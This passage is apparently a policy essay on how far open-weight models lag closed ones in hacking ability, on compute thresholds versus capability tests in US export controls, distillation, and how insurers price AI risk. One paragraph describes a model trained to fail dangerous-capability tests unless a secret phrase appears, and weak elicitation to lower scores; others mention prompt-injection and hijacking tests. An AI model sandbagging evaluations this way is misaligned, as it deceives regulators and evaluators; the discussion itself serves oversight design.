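Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people see open-weight models as dangerous. Barry uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3. That lag would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, which is the best result Irregular has found for an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

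### Which lag suits which decision

| Decision | Models to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| How long defenders have to prepare | Best closed model and best open-weight model from any country | Hacking without safeguards, including occasional successes and cost |
| Trade policy | Best US and best Chinese models, open or closed | Abilities that the policy aims to limit, and the reasons for the gap |
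| Which models to avoid | Models that a buyer could use now | Performance on the buyer's tasks, security, censorship and price |

A defender needs to know the shortest plausible lag. Suppose a bank takes five months to replace its exposed systems and starts the day a closed model shows a new hacking ability. Based on GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months, the bank would expect to finish a month early, but if the hacking lag of four months applies, it would finish a month late. Finishing early does the bank little harm, so it should plan around the bottom of UK AISI's range or start before the ability appears.

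Lags measured from the public release date also leave out the time when only the developer and its early partners have the closed model.

For trade policy, the relevant lag is the one between countries, but it doesn't show whether a policy caused it. Chinese models might be eight months behind because of limits on chips, or they might have been just as far behind without the limits. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, its score also reflects how well Moonshot got round the limits. An official would need to compare how the lag changed after a restriction with how it would probably have changed without one, which is much harder than fitting a line. Adoption also matters if the aim is to protect US companies' markets. CAISI (2025) found that a month after release, the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

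Someone deciding which models to avoid has little use for a lag in months. The lag doesn't measure whether a model is safe for a task such as summarising invoices, or how easily it can be hijacked. CAISI's reports contain other results that are more useful for this decision. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, but it was less resistant than US models to attacks designed for it. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so the risk of censorship depends on the language a company works in.

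Governments may also want to avoid a supplier for reasons that no capability test would change. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and that it's unclear how the order applies to models other companies have built from DeepSeek's. To comply, an agency needs to know where its software came from, however far the models lag.

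## Choosing between compute thresholds and capability tests in export controls

Export officials decide whether a company needs a licence to send an item to a certain destination. The item may be a chip, a model's weights (its trained parameters), or remote access to a data centre. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, makes these decisions. An agency that buys software can test it first, but export officials often have to decide about things that nobody has built yet.

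When chips leave the country, the models that the buyer will train on them don't exist yet, so there is nothing to test. For model weights, BIS can either test what the model can do or use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Why control lists use measurable properties

Exporters usually decide for themselves whether they need a licence. A company looks up its product on the control list and applies for a licence only if the product matches an entry that covers the destination. This works only if the company and a customs officer would get the same answer from the same data sheet. The law behind the controls also calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

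For AI chips, the main property is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. A second criterion, performance per unit of chip area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

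Chip designers can aim just below a published limit. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower chip-to-chip connections, and BIS changed its limits a year later. But BIS could at least work out from the specifications which chips a new limit would cover, whereas nobody can work out whether a capability limit would cover a model that hasn't been tested.

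### The 2025 rule on model weights

Days before President Biden left office, the government extended this approach to AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. It would take 20,000 A100s running at full speed about half a year to do that many. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 partner countries and refuse the others. Foreigners could still use the models through apps and online services.

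BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures when they appeared. It chose 10^26 operations partly because government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and partly because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing. BIS therefore based the threshold as much on where controls could still work as on where the danger began.

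The rule also contained a capability test, which exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model because there would be little reason to steal them. The legal text converted this test back into a compute threshold, measured in operations. Officials would use an aggregate of common benchmarks to determine how much compute it took to match the best open-weight model, and closed models trained with less were exempt. If open-weight models are several months behind closed ones, most closed models would have become exempt after about that long.

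Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how the threshold would have worked in practice.

### What needs a licence now

The current rules mostly cover chips and who uses them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the licensing policy for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse these applications, but it now reviews each one individually if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The total processing performance an exporter ships to China can be at most half of what it has sold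 in the United States for the same product.

On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). That left data centres in other countries that own the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to such customers. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, with an exemption for American companies. (BIS applies the rule but did not write it. BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.)

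Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s. Even at full speed, that many H200s would need more than four years to do 10^26 16-bit operations, so the limit covers projects far smaller than training a leading model. It makes more sense as a limit on running models and on kinds of training that need less compute.

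The November rule formally rescinded most of the 2025 framework, including the control-list entry for weights, and put no new threshold in its place. Commerce can still act against individual models, as it did in June with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but it was responding to a report about safeguards rather than a count of operations. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is also unclear which models the unpublished testing framework covers. Unlike chip exporters, who can look up their products, exporters of weights have to guess what will worry officials.

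### The case for compute as a first filter

If BIS wanted a general rule on weights again, it could start from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training with a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 2025 threshold. The developer knows this number when it plans the run, and the company that rents out the chips can roughly confirm it without seeing the model.

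| | Training compute | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes, from the training plan | No, although tests of earlier models help |
| Checkable by outsiders | Yes, roughly, from chip use | Only with access to the model and the test logs |
| Hard to game | Fairly, since using less compute usually makes a worse model | Less so, if the exporter controls the test |
| Closely tied to danger | Loosely | More closely, if the tasks resemble real threats |
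| Cheap to apply | Yes | No, it takes experts days or weeks |

Compute thresholds are better than capability tests in every respect except how closely they track danger, and danger is the reason for having the rule. Heim and Koessler accept this, and want compute to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to help determine which protections a model needs. The EU uses its own threshold of 10^25 operations in much this way.

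They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would match one that had originally needed 5.4 × 10^26. There are also reasons to raise it, since experience may show that models above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computing brings more small companies above it.

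### What the count of operations misses

A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argues that the link between compute and capability is breaking down. Google has an interest in the question because it would have to comply with compute thresholds. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model. Developers have since come to rely on the extra training behind reasoning models, which produces much larger capability gains per operation.

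Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems, though the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. That uses computing power after training, so a count of training compute leaves it out, as it does the tools around a model.

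At the time, the compute spent on reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute would grow from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in about five months. This weakens Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. They reasoned that later training usually adds about 1% to that compute, and at most about 14% among the language models they knew of. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, later training added about 20% and raised the model's score on a maths competition from 10% to 71%.

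The 2025 rule counted later training, but it exempted anyone who trained published weights further, as long as the extra training used no more than 25% of the original compute (or 2 × 10^25 operations, if that was more). Both of these reasoning runs would have fitted within that allowance. A company could have turned an open-weight model into a much more capable closed one and exported it without a licence.

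Compute is still useful as a filter. A model needs a strong base before reasoning training helps much, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Epoch AI also recommends combining compute with capability tests, so it disagrees with Heim and Koessler more about how long the current way of counting compute will work than about what compute is for.

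### Distillation

Distillation weakens a compute threshold more, because it lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else ran. A "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the usual compute count covers only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. That figure probably overstates what an outsider could do now. BERT was a small model from 2018, and DistilBERT's developers could see the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible word, while a customer of a commercial service usually gets only the text.

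A model's text output can still be very useful for training other models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5, as Kratsios had already alleged. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

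The objection to the $5.6 million figure is reasonable, and it also applies to a count of operations. Some details of the accusation are less convincing. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version of V3, but the dates as published don't fit.

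China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

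Export controls on weights can't do much about distillation, because the distiller only needs an account and the weights never leave the developer's computers. A rule on access could cover it, but BIS deliberately left access open in 2025 so that foreign customers could benefit from American models. The security agencies instead asked developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Limits on chips still help a little, since training the student model takes some compute, though less than training from scratch.

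Distillation would also have undermined the 2025 exemption for models no better than the best open-weight one. If Moonshot distilled Fable and published the resulting weights, it would have raised the exemption level. American companies could then have exported more of their own closed models without a licence.

### Could a capability test replace the threshold?

BIS already relies on one kind of performance test. Before exporting H200-class chips to China, a company must have an independent American laboratory confirm their specifications. The lab can't have a financial stake in the deal, and it picks the sample it tests from each batch. The exporter wants the chip to score low, so BIS also asks for an explanation of any change in the specifications since launch.

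Models are easier to test than chips in one respect, because every copy of the weights is identical and one test covers them all. But a chip has a maximum speed that a competent lab can measure, while a model's score depends on elicitation, so a tester whose client wants a low score can use weak prompts and too few attempts. The exporter could also train the model to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. BIS would need outside testers who can train the model further and inspect the exporter's training records.

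BIS could also compare the test results with the company's advertising. Developers want customers to believe that their models are excellent at programming, so a model that does badly at finding software flaws only when BIS tests it should arouse suspicion. This check doesn't work for biological weapons, because no company advertises that ability.

The test would have to cover the weights without their safeguards, since a foreign recipient can remove those. It should also allow for improvements after export. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that better prompting, tools and further training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. BIS needs a wider safety margin than a developer assessing its own online product, because a developer that underestimates its model can add filters later, while BIS can't add restrictions to a copy of the weights that a foreign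 intelligence service already has.

Neither a compute threshold nor a capability test helps once a model's weights are public. The 2025 rule did not cover published weights, so a developer that expected BIS to refuse a licence could have avoided applying for one by publishing the weights. Most companies wouldn't give away an expensive model for that reason, but one that already planned to publish would not have needed a licence. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A test before publication would be one such point, but a rule that stopped publication would face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment.

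### One model under three rules

Suppose an American developer wants to store the weights of a closed model in a foreign data centre. The developer trained the model with 6 × 10^25 operations, partly on answers from a larger model of its own, and the model is good enough at hacking to cross a capability threshold that BIS has set.

Suppose a developer wants to export the weights of a dangerous model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If BIS looks only at compute and uses the 2025 threshold of 10^26, the developer can export the weights without a licence. If BIS looks only at capability, the developer has to test the model first. With the test from the earlier examples, which detects 90% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones, there is a 90% chance that the model needs a licence. If BIS requires a test only for models above a compute threshold, the result depends on where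 it sets that threshold. At 10^26 nobody tests the model, while at 10^25 the result is the same as under the capability rule.

To compare the costs, suppose that developers want to export 1,000 closed models a year and 20 of them are dangerous. Of these 20, 12 are among the 30 models above 10^26 operations, 7 are among the 120 models between 10^25 and 10^26, and 1 is among the 850 smaller models. (These numbers are invented.)

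| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models that need a licence | Safe models that need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, at 10^26 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Capability test only | 1,000 | 18 | 98 |
| Filter at 10^26, then test | 30 | About 11 | About 2 |
| Filter at 10^25, then test | 150 | About 17 | About 13 |

A government that adds a capability test but keeps its old compute threshold catches fewer dangerous models than it would with the threshold alone. The test can only release models from control, and though it mainly releases safe ones, it also releases some dangerous ones. The government should therefore lower the threshold when it adds the test. With the threshold at 10^25, BIS catches almost as many dangerous models as it would by testing every model, while running 15% as many tests and raising far fewer false alarms.

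Even 150 tests may be too many. By May 2026, CAISI had reported completing only a little over 40 evaluations. If each test took one team two weeks, 150 would keep about six teams busy all year. BIS would probably need private laboratories, as it does for chips.

The other weakness is that distillation could move dangerous models below the filter. If five of the seven models in the middle group needed less than 10^25 operations, the lower filter would catch only about 13 of the 20, while testing everything would still catch 18. BIS could reduce this loss by also requiring a test for any model trained on the outputs of a model above the filter. An American developer that distils its own models has records of it, but a developer that secretly distilled someone else's model would have to admit it, which is less likely.

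### Which jobs a test can take over

For closed-weight models, regulators could use a good capability test to make the final decision on whether a model needs a licence and what security the recipient must have. They could also exempt a large model that the test shows to be harmless. They would still need a compute threshold to give developers advance notice, because a developer planning where to build its data centres needs to know before training whether it will face a test.

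BIS could also use tests to decide where to set the filter. If testers examined a sample of models just below it each year and found several dangerous ones, BIS would know the filter was too high.

A capability test can't replace the limits on chips and remote access. A company that ships 5,000 chips doesn't know what its customer will train in two years, and the customer may not know either. These rules have to rely on facts available at the time of sale, such as processing performance, the number of chips and the owner's nationality.

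Test results can still affect how strict the chip limits should be. In the 2025 rule, BIS set some quotas so that approved data centre companies outside the partner countries would have computing clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. Such a quota delays a dangerous model by about a year but doesn't prevent it. If testers find that last year's best model could already do serious harm, BIS would have to tighten the quota or accept that other countries will soon have such models.

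## Giving insurers evidence they can price

An export official mostly grants or refuses a licence, while an insurer can also adjust its price to small changes in risk. Insurers call the work of deciding whom to insure, and on what terms, underwriting. For AI it involves five decisions:

| Decision | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether to cover AI losses or exclude them | Whether anyone can estimate the losses at all |
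| Price | How often the system fails in this use, and what a failure costs |
| Limit, the most that the policy will pay | How large a single loss could be |
| Conditions | Which safeguards reduce losses, and whether the customer really has them |
| Total exposure to one model | How many customers depend on the model, and whether they would fail together |

An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from a policy's coverage. The last decision is about accumulation, where one failure leads to claims on many policies at once. Insurers protect themselves partly by buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but a reinsurer that covers many of them faces the same problem on a larger scale.

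### Why a capability score doesn't give a price

A premium starts from the expected loss. For an AI system, one can write it as:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = n \times f \times q \times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks the system does in a year, $f$ is the share it gets badly wrong, $q$ is the share of those mistakes that lead to a claim, and $s$ is the average size of a claim.

Suppose a shop's AI agent answers 100,000 questions a year. It gets 1 in 1,000 badly wrong, 1 in 100 of those mistakes leads to a claim, and the average claim is $2,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. If a clinic uses the same model for the same number of questions, with the same error and claim rates but an average claim of $500,000, the expected loss is $500,000. An insurer can't get any of these four numbers from a model's score on a hacking or biology test. A more capable model could cost the insurer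 more, because customers will trust it with more valuable work.

Claim sizes are especially hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples of losses from false AI content. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives.

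Testers can help more with estimating the failure rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes using performance tests in place of a long claims history, then adjusting the price for safeguards, industry and accumulation. Claims from two years ago involve systems that few customers still use, so a recent test may well be the better guide. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance on this basis, but the argument doesn't depend on this connection.

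The test has to cover the customer's own system, including its tools and permissions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses logs of an agent's actions to assess what it could delete, how far the damage could spread and how easily someone could undo it. It does not estimate claim rates, so an insurer still needs data from actual claims to learn how often mistakes lead to them.

### One thousand firms and one model

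Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The average total is $10 million a year, whatever causes the losses.

If the firms fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of losses is:

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$$

In about three years out of four, the insurer pays between $7 million and $13 million. If all the losses come from a fault in one shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

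The insurer needs enough capital for a bad year, and investors want a return on that capital. Suppose they want 8% a year on everything beyond the expected loss, and the insurer plans for a bad year of $20 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second:

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing $20 million or more in a year | About 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
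| Bad year that the insurer plans for | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per firm, before overheads | $10,800 | $89,200 |

Few firms would pay $89,200 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A perfect test of each firm's failure rate would give a result of 1% in both cases, so it would explain none of the difference in price.

Real portfolios are somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 firms were spread evenly over three models that failed independently, a single failure would cost about $333 million, though failures would happen three times as often. But *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen indicating that changing suppliers may not make the failures independent.

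Testers could give several models the same unusual inputs and count how often they fail on the same ones. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both would fail on only 0.01%. If both fail on 0.5%, switching suppliers gives much less protection than it seems to. Ordinary benchmark reports rarely include this figure, though anyone with both models' answers to each question could calculate it.

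Dangerous capability tests matter for another kind of accumulation, in which attackers use one model against many firms. Suppose a wave of automated hacking would cost 300 of the 1,000 firms $1 million each, on top of the ordinary independent losses. The insurer first puts the chance of this at 1 in 500 a year, then raises it to 1 in 100 after reading that a new model can break through a whole company network by itself.

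The average loss rises by only $2.4 million, or $2,400 per firm. But an insurer that wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200 previously left the attack out of its plans and now has to include it. The capital it needs for claims rises from about $20 million to about $310 million. It can raise more capital, buy reinsurance or cover fewer firms. The size of the jump is partly due to the one-in-200 rule, since a one-in-500 attack could bankrupt the insurer too. But insurers have to set a cutoff somewhere, and a capability test can show that an attack they left out is likely enough to include.

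To help insurers set prices, testers should report whether one attack method works on many kinds of network, what each attack costs and how quickly the model can exploit a newly published flaw. Speed matters because customers who all need a week to install an update are all exposed during that week. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites figures from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026.

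### What insurers exclude

Many business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026.

In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, made three generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages property. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 applies only to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and CG 35 08 only to injury or damage from products and completed work.

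It is unclear how far "arising out of" extends. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check a calculation and a bridge later cracks, the insurer and the engineer's firm could disagree for years about whether the crack arose out of AI. Another insurer, W. R. Berkley, wrote a broader exclusion for other kinds of liability policy. CSIS points out that this exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's weak allegation might be enough to remove the cover.

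Insurers have secured the right to use such clauses. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and others had filed to adopt the standard forms or their own versions, and a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force by midyear, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). But a filing doesn't show how many customers have the clause in their policies. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. One of the people who wrote the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

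He also defended exclusions, because an underwriter who cannot exclude one unpredictable risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Exclusions are reasonable for a small insurer with no AI expertise. But an insurer that excludes every AI loss has no use for tests of its customers' systems, and customers that run such tests get no insurance benefit from them. A clause that excluded only untested agents would give both the insurer and the customer a reason to care about the results.

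### What specialist insurers test

A few companies sell cover that names AI explicitly. They rely on quite different evidence:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI product's failure to perform as its seller guaranteed | Munich Re's own evaluation of the product, and regular performance reports |
| Armilla (liability cover since April 2025, up to $25 million) | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Public catalogues of AI security threats, at least for its product warranties |
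| AIUC (since July 2025, up to $50 million) | Liability for agents' false statements, data leaks and copyright infringement | An audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, with technical tests every quarter |

Most of the table comes from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Munich Re has the easiest measurement problem. If a seller guarantees that its product will catch 95% of fraudulent invoices, a tester can run it on invoices already known to be fraudulent or genuine and count how many of the fraudulent ones it catches. The contract defines what counts as failure, and the price rises with the volume of work.

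AIUC has to estimate how an agent will behave with customers who may be confused or hostile. Its tests include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads, and attempts to make the agent invent facts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the audit usually takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC helps the company fix gaps before the technical tests. The fixes should make the agent safer, but they also mean the score describes a system its owner has just prepared for inspection. The quarterly tests matter more to an insurer because they may show whether the improvements last.

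Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI-specific products, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They offered cover in 53% of those, left the matter unclear in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%.

The 53% is an upper bound because the researchers did not see the contracts and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. Several of the 55 threats also overlap, so the percentage can't show what share of actual losses insurers would pay.

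A companion study of 3,054 public incidents found little relation between the threats that insurers cover and the ones that occur. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data moves away from the training data, although the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and only three products covered it. Insurers may favour drift because they can define and test it. (Companies also have little reason to publicise a slow fall in accuracy, so drift is probably commoner than the incident record suggests.)

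The study did not cover losses that one model's failure causes across many insurers' customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream models for now. This would protect insurers from the billion-dollar year in the example above, but a small company that buys AI cover may be surprised that it doesn't apply when the underlying model fails.

### Models that insurers can't examine

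Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that insurers cannot assess models that developers release only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced", according to Global Reinsurance. He expects insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty.

Suppose an insurer knows only that a system causes a $1 million loss in between 0.2% and 5% of years. It may assume 5% and charge $50,000 a year. A firm whose true risk is 0.2% would then pay 25 times its expected loss, so it would probably go without insurance. The riskier firms would stay, so the insurer would be right to keep the price high. Economists call this adverse selection, and a credible test is one of the few remedies.

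Gallagher Re complains more broadly that benchmarks show how often models succeed but not how they fail, and that saturated benchmarks can't distinguish one customer from another. The broker wants tests of how often models invent facts, how consistent their decisions are, how they fail, and whether many deployments would fail together. It also wants testers to repeat these tests as models change. Such tests would be useful for pricing ordinary mistakes.

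The restriction on Mythos Preview seems a smaller problem than Pocock suggests. UK AISI's published tests of the model give insurers some evidence about the danger from attackers, and the publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well. To assess the losses that the few organisations with access might cause, an insurer could have asked those customers to run tests for it. Outsiders still lacked evidence about how the model fails in everyday office work, and that gap will affect many more policies if developers restrict more models for longer.

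More detailed results could in theory make insurance harder to buy, as Hirshleifer showed, but AI tests are far from being that precise.

### Whether insurers will make AI safer

Some people hope that insurers will become private regulators, refusing cover to careless companies and charging careful ones less. Trout (2026) makes the case for this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, drawing on research from before he joined AIUC. Property insurers funded safety standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash tests. They benefited because fewer accidents meant fewer claims, and lower premiums attracted more customers.

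Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. Insurers eventually agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, and moved from yearly questionnaires to continuous scans of customers' systems. CSIS is more critical, because the market took about 20 years to mature and never built a proper way to verify what customers did. Both accounts can be true, since a scan from outside can find an old web server but can't show whether anyone reads the security alerts. An AI agent that works inside a company would be even harder to inspect from outside.

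The older security requirements may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she has an interest in the claim. It is still plausible, because requiring a second proof of identity does not stop an authorised agent from deleting the wrong database.

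Cyber insurance also produced some bad behaviour. Trout describes insurers providing lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's liability but made another breach more likely. Trout proposes that governments require disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

One objection to relying on insurers is that they have little data on AI losses. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years, and no specialist insurer in the study had published detailed loss records. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had almost no data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years turned out to be about right. The government's estimate was one per 20,000. So insurers can sometimes price a new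 danger well, but reactors stay much the same for decades, while an AI customer may change models between policy renewals.

A harder objection is that the worst harms exceed any policy's limit. CSIS reports that specialist cover stops at $25–50 million per customer, and that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. An insurer whose limit is $50 million saves no more by preventing a $50 billion accident than by preventing a $50 million one. It therefore has good reason to pay for tests of common failures and much less reason to pay for tests of biological weapons capability.

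Customers may also take less care once they have insurance, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm could spend $6,000 a year on human checks that cut its chance of a $1 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. The checks save $8,000 a year on average, so an uninsured firm should pay for them. A fully insured firm whose premium never changes saves nothing and may skip them. The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $8,000 for firms that have the checks, but only if it can tell that the checks exist and work.

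Trout accepts that moral hazard is real, but argues that insurance can still help where companies were already taking too little care, which describes AI developers in a race fairly well. Trout is answering Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will set prices in a way that encourages safety. On current evidence, insurers could plausibly reduce the everyday mistakes of chatbots and agents, where tests are cheap and claims will accumulate. There is much less reason to expect insurers to restrain a developer's most dangerous model.

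### Independent verifiers

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to check companies' AI systems against auditable standards. An insurer would then know which model a customer uses, how it is set up and whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS also wants NIST to run a database of AI incidents, since verifiers need to know which safeguards prevent losses.

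The verifiers' independence would depend partly on who pays them. AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that inflated their clients' ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on any bad agent it certified.

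That reply is somewhat persuasive, but Leung and colleagues list AIUC among the agencies that sell policies backed by other insurers' money. Those insurers may bear most of a large loss, and if so, they should want to choose the testers themselves. They could pay for the test and recover the cost through the premium. A licensing body could also publish how often the systems each verifier approved later led to claims, which would make lenient verifiers easier to spot.

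### A government backstop

Verification doesn't solve the problem of accumulation, where many customers have losses at once. An insurer can know everything about 1,000 customers and still be unable to pay if they all make claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues think private markets could cover catastrophes that cost in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not a collapse of critical infrastructure.

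CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, under which the government would pay losses above a certain level. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the United States. The argument for preparing early comes from terrorism insurance. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then restricted cover or left the market. Construction projects stalled because lenders required insurance, and the government had to step in.

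The comparison with nuclear power is loose, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas any business can deploy an AI agent. A backstop would also need a clear definition of the event that triggers it, because a model could go offline for a day without much harm, or give subtly bad medical advice for months without anyone declaring an incident.

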